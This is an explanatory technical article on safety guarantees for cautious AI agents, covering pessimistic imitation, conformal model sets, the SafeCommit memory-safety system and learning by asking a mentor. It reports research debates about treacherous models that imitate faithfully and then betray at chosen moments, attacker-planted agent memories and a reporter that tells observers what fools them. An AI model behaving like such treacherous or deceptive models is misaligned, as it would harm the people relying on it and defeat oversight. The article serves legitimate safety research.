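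The bound also applies to each action separately, so small risks can add up. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted a 10 percent risk at each step. If every action carried that risk, the agent would have a 93 percent chance of dying within a 25-step episode.

Both experiments used models that a computer could list and weigh one by one. For larger classes, Bengio and colleagues expect that finding the α-set will be much harder than estimating the posterior weights. A neural network might learn to approximate the posterior, but the guardrail also has to find the theory in the α-set that gives harm the highest probability.

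### Guessing the weight of the truth

All these guarantees depend on the prior weight of the true model, which the designer doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight, but say they can't offer general guidance on how to estimate it.

Suppose a designer wants a 99 percent guarantee and sets α to a hundredth of the guessed weight. If the guess is 100 times too high, the guarantee disappears. If it is too low, α is smaller than necessary and the imitator may ask more often. Reducing α tenfold raises the limit on asking by a factor of 1,000.

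Michael Cohen announced the imitator in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the comments, Koen Holtman, an AI researcher, tested the α-rule on a class of ten billion equally weighted models. The false models all copy the demonstrator perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, then predict an action that kills the demonstrator.

With α = 0.0001, the agent keeps only 10,000 of these models. The true one is almost certainly missing, so no model vetoes the killing. If α is below one in ten billion, the agent keeps them all, and it asks for help instead because the true model gives the killing a probability of 0. Cohen had pointed out that the imitator can ask for help rarely and still ask at the right moment, because the false models' treachery prompts the request.

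The α-rule and the β-rule can both protect a true model with very little weight if the designer makes the cut-off fine enough. Here, the β-rule would also keep every model if 1 − β were below one in ten billion, although Holtman gave the α-rule much of the credit for this result and saw it as a major difference between the rules. The α-rule has the other advantages of giving fewer vetoes to large groups of low-weight models and having a finite limit on asking.

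A realistic model of a person would start with far less weight than one in ten billion. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, suggested in the same discussion that the weight would probably be less than 2^(-100 trillion). He also described a case in which the number of questions must grow in inverse proportion to the true model's weight. In his example, an agent has N equally likely models and must make N decisions. In all but one of these decisions, a single false model vetoes the right action. In the remaining decision, only the true model vetoes a catastrophic action. The agent can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time.

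Cohen accepted the argument but thought such a case would be unrealistic at the start. Most false models would make obvious mistakes, so even a few observations would remove a large share of them. The important comparison after that is between the true model's weight and the combined weight of models that predict well but would later cause harm. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that these treacherous models would outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

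The designer can let the demonstrator make every choice for a while, then use the resulting posterior weights as the new prior weights. Cohen and colleagues expect this to raise the true model's weight quickly if many false models make early mistakes. The method works slowly if each false model errs at a different step, and it doesn't help against models like Holtman's, which predict correctly at first and err only later.

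If the prior favours short descriptions, the true model's weight also depends on the language the designer uses to write the models. Cohen and colleagues say there are no clear criteria for choosing this language. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, argued in the forum discussion that any two reasonable languages give similar weights. Christiano worried that a treacherous model could exploit even a small flaw in the prior.

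A difference of one bit can change the agent's decision. Suppose again that each extra bit halves a model's weight, and that changing the language shortens model E in the worked example by one bit and leaves the other models unchanged. E's weight rises from 0.001 to about 0.002. Before the change, an agent with α = 0.0015 or β = 0.9985 leaves E out of the set and accepts the action. After the change, either rule includes E, and the agent refuses.

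## Conformal prediction sets as model sets

A designer who sets a cut-off on posterior weight has to guess the prior weight of the true model. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1999, needs no prior. The designer looks at how implausible the truth appeared in past cases, and the agent keeps every candidate that appears no more implausible than the truth usually did.

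### Calibrating a threshold

The version that practitioners use most is split conformal prediction. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, it has four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a candidate fits the evidence in a case, and fix it before looking at the cases in step 2.
2. Collect n past cases in which someone later found out the truth, and score the true candidate in each.
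3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank (1 − η)(n + 1), rounded up, where η is the accepted probability that the set misses the truth.
4. In a new case, keep every candidate that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the agent in the worked example has nine past cases in which investigators later established the true model. The true models scored 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.0. With η = 0.2, the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is 2.4. In the new case, models A to E score 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.9. The agent keeps A to D and accepts the action in both case 1 and case 2. With η = 0.1, the rank is 9 and the threshold rises to 4.0, so the agent also keeps model E and refuses the action because of E's veto.

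With η = 0.05, the rank is 10 but there are only nine scores, so the threshold is infinite and the agent keeps every candidate. To exclude anything, the agent needs at least 1/η − 1 past cases, which is 19 for an error level of 5 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent.

### Coverage without a prior

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although each card changes the odds for the next.

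Suppose the nine past cases and the new one are exchangeable. Then the score of the true model in the new case is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten true models' scores. With η = 0.2, the agent excludes the true model only if its score is above the eighth-lowest past score. It must then rank ninth or tenth, which has probability 2 in 10. In general, the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − η, and ties can only raise this probability.

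This argument works for any score. A poor score makes the sets larger but doesn't weaken the guarantee, so a designer can penalise arbitrary clauses. If models with such clauses were rarely true in past cases, the threshold will usually be low enough to exclude a contrived model, even one that fits the data perfectly.

The designer does need to know what was true in the past cases. An audit can settle a plain fact, such as whether a file was out of date. Probabilities are harder, because one harmless outcome does not reveal whether the probability of harm was 0.0001 or 0.9. The method in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) therefore uses data that pair each case with its true probability distribution. ("Credal set" is another name for a set of probability distributions.)

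*probly* (2026) includes a version that keeps every distribution within a calibrated distance of the predicted one. When the only outcomes are harm and no harm, this distance is the difference in the probability of harm. If the predicted probability of harm is 0.0001 and the distance is 0.005, the agent considers probabilities up to 0.0051. It accepts the action in case 1, where the break-even probability is about 0.0099, and refuses it in case 2, where the break-even probability is about 0.0007.

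### Average cases and particular cases

Statisticians call this guarantee marginal coverage because it averages over all the cases the agent might meet and all the past cases the designer might have collected. With only nine independent past cases and η = 0.2, there is a 7 percent chance that the resulting threshold will miss the truth in more than 40 percent of new cases. Collecting more past cases makes this much less likely.

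More past cases do not solve the other problem, which is that coverage is an average over all cases. If 95 percent of cases are routine and 5 percent are hazardous, sets that contain the truth in every routine case and in no hazardous one still have 95 percent coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives the example of subgroups of patients who receive inaccurate predictions.

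A designer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group of cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds within every group, but each group needs enough past cases of its own. If a group has no past cases, the agent keeps every model.

No method can usefully guarantee coverage for each individual case, called conditional coverage, without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if cases vary continuously, so that no two are alike, any method with this guarantee must keep any given candidate with probability at least 1 − η. An agent could do as well by ignoring the data and keeping every candidate with probability 1 − η and none otherwise.

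The proof uses a contrived distribution, which can be built for any exact case and any candidate. It matches the data except for a tiny chance of meeting that exact case, in which the candidate is always true. The data almost certainly contain no such case, so they cannot rule this distribution out. A method that guarantees coverage in that case therefore has to keep the candidate and, by the same argument, every other candidate. Cohen and Hutter's copy-until-E model is hard to exclude for the same reason.

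### SafeCommit

Mayur Akewar and Ravi Ranjan designed *SafeCommit* for AI agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date, contradictory or planted by an attacker. A "world" in their system is one interpretation of the facts that matter for safety.

In their example, an agent has to delete temporary files and email a completion note. According to its memory, the folder is disposable and the recipient is approved. Three worlds are plausible: both memories are right, the folder now holds shared results, or an attacker planted the address. Deleting is unsafe if the folder is shared, and sending is unsafe if the address was planted, so the agent can do neither while all three worlds remain plausible.

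The agent builds its set by listing possible worlds and discarding any that contradict hard evidence, such as worlds with impossible timestamps. It scores the rest on the age and source of the records, their consistency, and their agreement with current tool outputs and policy. It then keeps the worlds that score at or below a conformal threshold.

The agent can merge worlds that agree on which actions are safe, and its decisions will not change. With three possible actions, at most eight worlds remain after merging, one for each pattern of safe and unsafe actions, however many the agent started with. Merging saves computation but does not weaken a veto, because one remaining world can still block an action.

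The agent takes an action only if it is safe in every world in the set, so it can act unsafely only if the true world is missing from the set. If the true world was on the original list, the probability of an unsafe act is therefore at most η. If the agent fails to list the true world with probability m, the bound becomes m + (1 − m)η, which is at most m + η.

When no action passes, the agent can run a probe, a check with few side effects. Looking up who owns the folder could rule out the shared-results world, while asking the user "are you sure?" might settle nothing. The agent picks the probe it expects to remove the most blocking weight for the effort it takes. If no probe is worthwhile or the agent has reached its limit on probing, it waits, refers the decision to a person or declines to act.

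Akewar and Ranjan tested the system in a simulator, with η = 5 percent and at most two probes per episode. They ran it ten times, each time with 2,000 episodes for calibration and 4,000 for testing:

| Agent | Unsafe acts | Tasks completed | Fell back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the best-scoring world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Declines when the top scores are close | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% |
| Makes a random check, then acts on its best guess | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
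| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Requiring unanimity alone made the agent much safer but stopped it from acting in more than half the episodes. Allowing a single probe raised the completion rate to 95.1 percent, and allowing more than two did not raise it further. Unsafe acts were rarer than η because the agent can still choose a safe action when its set omits the true world. Much of the improvement came from checking itself, since even the agent that made a random check kept its rate of unsafe acts just under 5 percent.

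The conditions were favourable. Each episode had only three to six worlds, the probes always gave correct answers, and the agent knew exactly which actions were safe in each world. The true world was always on the list.

In a separate experiment, Akewar and Ranjan sometimes left the true world off the list. Unsafe acts rose to 6.2 percent when it was missing in 5 percent of episodes and to 10.1 percent when it was missing in about 10 percent, and the agent still never fell back. The remaining worlds could agree on a harmful action, and probes could only distinguish among the worlds on the list.

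The threshold formula in *SafeCommit* also falls short when there are too few past cases, because it uses the highest past score instead of an infinite threshold. With nine cases and η = 5 percent, this guarantees only 90 percent coverage instead of 95. The simulator had enough cases to avoid the problem.

Akewar and Ranjan also suggest, but do not test, a "soft certificate" that lets the agent act if the worlds in which the action is unsafe have a combined weight below some tolerance. In the worked example, a tolerance of 1 percent would remove model E's veto in both cases. If the weights were accurate probabilities, the chance of an unsafe act would be at most η plus the tolerance. This bound does not hold if the weights are inaccurate, so the designer again has to rely on the weights, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

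### Coverage of the chosen action

The 2.5 percent figure for SafeCommit without probes is a share of all episodes, including those in which the agent did nothing. The agent acted in 47.2 percent of episodes, so about 5.3 percent of its actions were unsafe, slightly more than η. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which also covers all episodes.

In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) warn that safe decisions elsewhere can hide the risks of one action, such as surgery. They calibrate the sets so that coverage holds separately for each action, among the cases in which the agent takes it. This is difficult because changing the sets also changes which action the agent takes. The agent may become more cautious as a result and choose a safe default in borderline cases where a specialised action would have been better.

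Choosing between actions can also undermine coverage if each action has its own set of possible outcomes. Suppose the set for one action misses a bad outcome in 5 percent of cases, and the set for another does so in a different 5 percent. A missed bad outcome makes an action look better than it is. If this always leads the agent to choose that action, the set for the chosen action misses a bad outcome in 10 percent of cases. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, therefore require coverage of the outcome of whichever action the agent chooses. A model set avoids this problem if each model describes the consequences of every action, because a set that contains the true model then covers the consequences of all the actions at once.

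### Losses outside the set

Conformal sets suit an agent that wants a high minimum payoff and accepts a probability η of getting less. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that if such an agent knows only the set of possible outcomes and the set's coverage, and η is below one half, its best policy is to choose the action with the highest worst-case payoff within the set. The paper also proves that an agent with well-chosen sets does as well by this standard as one that knows the full probability distribution.

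Their best sets contain the outcomes for which the chosen action yields at least the floor, so they exclude the outcomes in which it does worst. A designer who chose a model set this way would exclude model E first, because it is the only model under which the action does badly.

The floor does not limit how much the agent loses when it falls through. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider an agent that cares about its expected loss. They show that the worst expected loss compatible with the coverage guarantee is

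worst loss inside the set + η × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term is zero if the worst loss outside is no greater than the worst loss inside. In the worked example with η = 0.2, the set contains models A to D, and the worst expected value in case 1 is 0.8 × 9.5 − 0.2 × 899, or about −172. The agent refuses the action that it would have accepted by looking only inside the set.

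Model E therefore influences the decision again, though its influence is scaled down by η. The agent would accept the action only if η were below about 1 percent in case 1 and 0.02 percent in case 2. Excluding E at those levels requires at least 95 past cases in case 1 and 5,400 in case 2. With only that many, E would also have to score worse than the true model did in every one of them. If some model outside the set predicts an unlimited loss, the agent would reject the action for any η above zero.

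Research on imprecise probability leads to almost the same figure. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, build on a method that turns conformal scores into upper limits on probability. The method takes a candidate's score together with the nine past scores and finds the share of the ten that are at least as high as the candidate's. For models A to E, the shares are 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. A probability distribution is allowed if it gives no group of candidates more than the highest share in that group. Every allowed distribution gives A to D a combined probability of at least 0.8, and A to D, the conformal set for η = 0.2, is the smallest group with that property. But some allowed distributions give E a probability of 0.2, and under the worst of them the action in case 1 has a value of −172, so an agent that consulted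 every allowed distribution would refuse.

### Catastrophes with no past cases

If a kind of catastrophe has never happened, no past case has a true model that predicts it, so the agent can't learn from the true models' scores how such a model would score. If the catastrophe accounts for less than a fraction η of all cases, the agent can miss it every time and still achieve the promised coverage.

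A separate threshold for catastrophic cases does not help, because without past catastrophes the agent keeps every model, including the contrived ones. Wang and Dobriban's penalty makes the agent allow for catastrophes outside the set, but someone has to specify how large the loss could be.

### Changing conditions and repeated decisions

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ systematically from past ones. This can happen because of new tools, new users, or an attacker who plants records to make a false model score well. Exchangeability is especially doubtful for an untried action, because the past cases all involved other actions.

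Akewar and Ranjan recommend recalibrating after such changes and keeping separate thresholds for different kinds of action. A threshold based on reversible file edits, for example, should not govern financial transactions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lets a designer give more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. For data that depend on one another, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that coverage is at least 1 − η minus some explicit penalties. If these total 3 percentage points, a 95 percent guarantee becomes 92 percent. The designer still has to know how strong the dependence is.

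Even if every case is exchangeable, errors accumulate over many decisions. With η = 5 percent and independent errors, an agent that makes 20 decisions has a 64 percent chance of excluding the true model at least once. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing the total allowed risk among the decisions. If the total is 5 percent, each of the 20 decisions gets 0.25 percent, and the agent needs at least 399 past cases to exclude any model.

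Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops exchangeability altogether. As Overman and Bayati (2026) explain in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent adjusts its level of caution after each decision by

step size × (observed loss − target loss),

where losses lie between 0 and 1. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises caution by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful one. A designer could use the score threshold as the level of caution, so that each harmful action lets more models into the set.

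Adding up these adjustments over T decisions gives

average loss = target loss + (final caution − initial caution) / (step size × T).

If caution cannot rise forever, the last term shrinks towards zero or stays negative, and the long-run average loss is at most the target. Caution stops rising if a sufficiently cautious agent eventually causes little or no harm, for example by always taking a safe default. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the cases.

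However, the agent has to observe its losses, and it becomes more cautious only after causing harm. A target of 5 percent allows one action in 20 to be fully harmful, which may be tolerable for bad file edits but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

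## Removing a veto by gathering evidence

An agent can try to refute the model that blocks the action instead of weakening the unanimity rule. This preserves the safety guarantee as long as the evidence contains no errors, because accurate evidence never refutes the true model. The drawback is that the agent has to keep refusing or asking for help until no remaining model vetoes the action.

### Learners that never guess

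Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that must either predict correctly or say "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer. The simplest version keeps every model that fits the data so far (the "version space") and predicts only when they all agree. When it says "I don't know", at least two models disagree, so the right answer rules out at least one of them. If the learner starts with |H| models, including the true one, and the answers have no noise, it says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

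One of their examples is a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight every time unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner doesn't know who they are. If the patrons are Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible pairs and therefore six models. Three evenings might go like this:

| Guests | Models predicting a fight | Owner's prediction | What happens | Models left | Groups (of 7) the owner can now predict |
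|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob, Cal | 0 of 6 | No fight | No fight | 6 | 1 |
| Ann | 2 of 6 | Don't know | No fight | 4 | 2 |
| Ann, Bob | 1 of 4 | Don't know | Fight | 1 | 7 |

On the third evening, three of the four remaining models predicted peace. The fourth did not, and it was right that Bob is the instigator and Cal the peacemaker. The owner needed only two refusals. The worst sequence of guests would have required four, and the general limit is five.

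There can be far fewer than |H| − 1 refusals if one answer refutes many models. Suppose each model puts a hidden point at a different place on a map, and each answer gives the distance from some spot to that point. There are infinitely many models, but three refusals are enough to find the point.

In other cases, a learner that never guesses may have to refuse to predict extremely often. Suppose a machine has 40 switches and runs only if certain ones are on. A learner that guesses "it won't run" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may have to refuse about a million times.

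Noise makes a veto harder to remove, because a single observation may no longer refute any model. In the worked example, a harmless trial is possible under all five models. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma. Waiting to delete a model means more refusals, but deleting one too soon risks losing the true model. About 18,400 observations are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, according to a formula from Li and colleagues.

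The bar opens whatever the owner predicts, so the owner always finds out what happens. But a cautious agent that refuses to act may learn nothing, because the action doesn't take place. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) notes a similar problem in prediction, where an abstention need not change the version space, so counting eliminated models gives no limit on the number of abstentions.

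### How often unanimity permits an answer

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, consider a learner that is trained on n labelled examples and then classifies new cases from the same source. It answers only if all the surviving models agree, so it never makes a mistake. They prove that no other method that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. If a method answered a case on which two surviving models disagreed, a surviving model that gives a different answer might be the true one.

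Their bound implies that, with 95 percent probability, the learner declines at most a share

(0.69|H| + 3) / n

of new cases. With 100 models and 1,000 examples, that is about 7 percent. With 1,000 models, the learner needs nearly ten times as many examples for the same result. A learner that always answers and tolerates a few errors needs far fewer, because its requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

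El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this bound is close to the best possible, using models that resemble contrived ones, each of which treats one case as an exception. An ordinary example refutes only the model that treats that case as the exception, so the learner has to rule out the models one at a time.

If there are infinitely many models, the learner may never answer a new case. In one example, the cases lie on two curves that bulge towards each other, and the true model is a straight line between them. The learner can be sure only about cases inside the polygons formed by the examples on each curve, and every new case falls just outside them. With more favourable data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, the share of cases it answers approaches 100 percent.

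### Christiano's hard case

Christiano's example of N equally likely models and N decisions, from the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, also rules out models one at a time. On an ordinary decision, only one false model has a veto, and the answer refutes only that model. If the dangerous decision, which only the true model vetoes, comes last, the agent asks N − 1 times, which is exactly the limit given by Li and colleagues. If it comes at a random point, the agent asks about N/2 times on average, because the answer to the dangerous decision refutes all the remaining false models at once.

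Michael Cohen thought that real malign models would be easier to refute. The hidden actors in these models would tend to choose the same important moments to betray the agent, so one question could expose many of them. None would gain by choosing a worse moment just to use up the agent's questions. Christiano replied that if there are a billion competent malign models and the agent will ask only a billion questions, it should expect to lose at least as much as it would from a betrayal at the billionth-best opportunity. Cohen answered that each attempt at betrayal would trigger a question.

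### Kosoy's margin rule

Vanessa Kosoy suggested reducing the number of questions by giving less power to models with little weight. Suppose each model predicts one of two actions with certainty. Let m be an upper limit on the combined prior weight of the malign models, and t a lower limit on the prior weight of the true one. The agent discards every model lighter than t and then follows two rules:

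- If the models behind one prediction outweigh those behind the other by more than m, or if no model supports the other, act on it.
- Otherwise, ask.

The malign models can shift the balance by at most m, so a prediction with a larger lead would still win without them.

The agent asks roughly log₂(1/m) + m/t questions. At first, the surviving models weigh much more than m in total. The agent asks only when the two sides are nearly equal in weight, so each answer removes about half the total, and this stage takes about log₂(1/m) questions. Once the remaining weight is close to m, each answer still removes at least one model, which weighs at least t, so about m/t questions remain. If m is 0.001 and t is 0.00001, the agent asks about 110 questions in total, whereas a unanimity rule could require nearly 100,000.

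The margin rule does not help in Christiano's hard case, where m is (N − 1)/N and t is 1/N, so m/t is N − 1.

The rule can also remove a model's veto without refuting the model. If the agent applied the rule to the worked example, models A to D would outweigh E by 0.998, so the agent would act in both cases for any m below 0.998. Acting is safe if E is malign, but not if E is true and the other models are wrong without being malign. Kosoy excludes the latter possibility by assuming that any predictor without malign models is safe. This assumption is more plausible for models of a trusted person's choices than for models of the world. In another comment, Kosoy called a similar assumption "cheating", because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless model.

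Christiano agreed that the rule settled the number of questions when people's choices are predictable. If the choices are partly random, he expected the number to grow with the square of m/t, which would turn 100 questions into 10,000. He also worried about how much computation so many models would need, and what would happen if many AI systems stopped to ask at once.

They disagreed mainly about the size of m/t. Christiano defended his figure of 2¹⁰⁰ by comparing the lengths of the models. If the true model takes a trillion bits to write down, a malign model that is one ten-billionth shorter has a 100-bit advantage. He would have been surprised if the two lengths matched more closely than that.

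Cohen expected the true model to be shorter than a malign one. A malign model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to give a wrong one, so removing the second part should save bits. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to write than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

Kosoy argued that m/t could be large only if we were almost certainly living in a malign simulation already, but later withdrew the argument. Kosoy then proposed a prior designed to remove the malign models' advantage. All three argued from first principles, without a measurement of m/t.

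### Learning from plans that worked

An agent can also lift vetoes without asking anyone. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) describes a planner that learns only from records of successful plans. The planner uses an action only when every fact that held each time the action worked holds again. Suppose the only record shows a truck driving from a depot to a shop while a package waits at the shop. The planner will repeat the drive only if the package is there. A second record of the same drive, with the package elsewhere, removes that condition.

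In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) show that the planner keeps a condition if at least one model consistent with the records includes it. They prove that no other model guaranteed to be safe given the same records allows more plans. El-Yaniv and Wiener's result about unanimity has the same form. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) keeps the whole version space and derives both a cautious model, whose plans always work, and a permissive model, which misses no workable plan.

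By Stern and Juba's formula, a planner needs at most about 3,600 records to solve 90 percent of new problems, with 95 percent confidence, in a world with one truck, one package and three locations. In practice, it may need far fewer. Juba and colleagues tested a version that applies what it learns about one truck to every truck. It recovered the true rules of twelve standard planning domains from at most two records each. In these simple domains, actions had fixed effects and the planner could observe everything.

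The results also depend on which conditions the models can express. Suppose the records show ferry trips on a Monday and a Wednesday. In Stern and Juba's language, a condition can require a particular day but can't exclude one. No single day appears in both records, so the planner concludes the day doesn't matter and takes the ferry on Tuesday. Juba and colleagues also allow negative conditions. Their planner would keep "it is not Tuesday" as a possible condition until it saw a successful Tuesday trip. Without negative conditions, the planner avoids a contrived veto, but it would also miss a real danger that occurred only on Tuesdays.

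### Asking before an irreversible act

Stern and Juba's planner never uses an action that is missing from the records. An agent with a mentor can ask for help instead. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for a mentor with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying them.

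Even with a mentor, the agent needs some way to generalise from the answers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 100 questions. The agent then has to guess in at least 99 percent of the sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but over a million decisions the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

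Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. And if the mentor's action was right in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk limited by how different the situations are. The agent takes the action its learned policy recommends if the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. As the period grows longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both approach zero.

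This can take a very long time. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues limit the number of questions over T decisions to roughly T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), where d is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million decisions could require about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten. With ten features, halving the share of decisions that need a question would take about four million times as many decisions.

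They also extend the guarantee to agents whose actions permanently change their situation, proving that such an agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. They argue that some earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, cover only the agent's performance from wherever it has ended up, so an agent already in Hell counts as a success if it does as well as possible there.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) distinguishes between handing control to a mentor for safety and doing so for learning. For safety, the agent hands over control when its expected value falls to a set level, which happens only a constant number of times. Mentors also take over for exploration, for at most about T^(2/3) log T of the first T steps.

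The similarity assumption deals with contrived models in advance. If a Tuesday ferry counts as similar to a Monday one, the agent can take it without checking every possible objection. But the measure of similarity has to reflect real dangers. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, two spots on an X-ray measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the spots as nearly the same.

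### Being pessimistic about less

The selective pessimism that Cohen suggested in *Safety cases for Pessimism* limits vetoes to a list of chosen questions. If lying is on the list, a designer can collect examples of truths and lies and punish every lie. A model that fits these data might punish even subtle lies that no person would catch, and a pessimistic agent has to take that model seriously. Contrived models can still cause vetoes, such as one that treats every sentence containing "Tuesday" as a lie, but a few harmless true sentences containing that word would refute it.

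This works well for lying because the designer can safely produce examples of lies, but nobody can safely produce examples of a new kind of catastrophe. If the designer leaves the danger in the worked example off the list, the agent averages over its models and acts in case 1, even if E is right. If the designer includes it, E keeps its veto in both cases.

Cohen's idea of making bad models more complex comes from work on a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond. One reporter states whether the diamond is there. Another states what a person watching the cameras would believe, so a thief can fool it. Both fit the training data. If the honest reporter takes ten more bits to describe, it has about a thousandth of the other's weight, and α must be below 0.001 to keep it. If training makes the other reporter ten bits longer, the two have equal weight and the designer can raise α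 to 0.5. Contrived models with much less weight then lose their vetoes.

It is hard to find training that penalizes only the bad models. A higher α could also exclude a complex model that correctly predicts a real hazard. Cohen notes that many proposals for the diamond problem seem to make the bad reporter more complex, but this does not guarantee that the true model stays in the plausible set.

### Vetoes that only the dangerous act can test

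Some objections are safe to check. An inspector can look for a crack in a dam, and the agent in *SafeCommit* can look up who owns a folder. But if the blocking model makes the same predictions as its rivals about everything the agent can safely observe, the agent can distinguish them only by taking the blocked action. Cohen and Hutter designed their copy-until-E model to have this property.

A smaller trial sometimes helps. In case 1 of the worked example, a trial at a thousandth of the full size would lose at most 1. An agent using the unanimity rule would still refuse, because the trial has a negative expected value under E, but a person might accept the risk. Ten harmless trials would count heavily against E if the probability of harm doesn't depend on size, but they wouldn't test a model that predicts harm only at full size.

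A mentor can run the full-size trial, but this only changes who takes the risk. If E is true, the mentor's first attempt has a 90 percent chance of causing the harm.

An averaging agent might run the experiment itself. In case 2, it would reject a single attempt, because the expected value is −4.78. But it would accept a plan to try the action and repeat it only if the first attempt was harmless. A harmless result would cut E's weight to about 0.0001 and make the second attempt worth about 7.4, which raises the value of the whole plan to about 2.6. Under E, the plan is worth about −14,800, so an agent using the unanimity rule would reject it.

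In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers agents that have no mentor and can only follow a baseline policy or do nothing. These agents avoid irreparable mistakes by doing nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. If nobody else supplies evidence about such a situation, the agent has no safe way to make it familiar, and the veto remains until a designer changes the rule.

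## Epsilon-contamination and other neighbourhoods of a reference model

One way to change the rule is to stop giving each model a vote of its own. The designer chooses a single reference model, P, and a small probability, ε, that P is wrong. The agent then considers every mixture of the form

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where Q can be any model at all. It acts only if the action beats the default under every mixture. A contrived model can still serve as Q, but its weight is never more than ε.

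Statisticians call this set of mixtures an ε-contamination class, where ε is the contamination share. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, describe an agent who is almost certain of one set of probabilities but fears, with probability ε, that this conviction is "completely wrong" and that the agent knows nothing.

### From faulty readings to doubtful priors

Epsilon-contamination began with the statistician Peter Huber's 1964 work on measurement errors. He considered data in which most readings follow a normal curve but a share ε are gross errors from an unknown source. A few such errors can ruin an ordinary average, so Huber looked for estimates that work well whatever the source. His approach later inspired rules for trimming outlying models.

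*Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors* (Sivaganesan, 1993) traces how the idea spread to Bayesian statistics. In 1973 Huber applied the same mixtures to a prior and asked how far the posterior probability of a claim could vary if Q could be anything. In 1986 James Berger and Mark Berliner studied a narrower class, in which the mixture must keep the general shape of the reference. Here ε measures how much the designer distrusts the prior an expert supplied.

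### The worst case and the break-even share

The lowest expected value of an action across the class is its lower expectation. Let V be the action's expected value under P, and L the loss if it turns out harmful. A mixture's expected value is 1 − ε times the value under P plus ε times the value under Q. The worst Q makes the harm certain, so the lower expectation is

(1 − ε)V − εL.

The agent acts if this is above 0, which means that V must exceed ε(V + L). The break-even share is therefore

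ε* = V/(V + L),

and the agent acts only if ε is below it.

In the worked example, let P be the weighted average of models A to D. It gives harm a probability of about 0.000085.

| | Case 1 (L = 1,000) | Case 2 (L = 15,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Value under P | 9.91 | 8.73 |
| Break-even share ε* | 0.0098 | 0.00058 |
| Lower expectation with ε = 0.0005 | 9.41 | 1.23 |
| Lower expectation with ε = 0.001 | 8.90 | −6.28 |
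| Lower expectation with ε = 0.01 | −0.18 | −141 |

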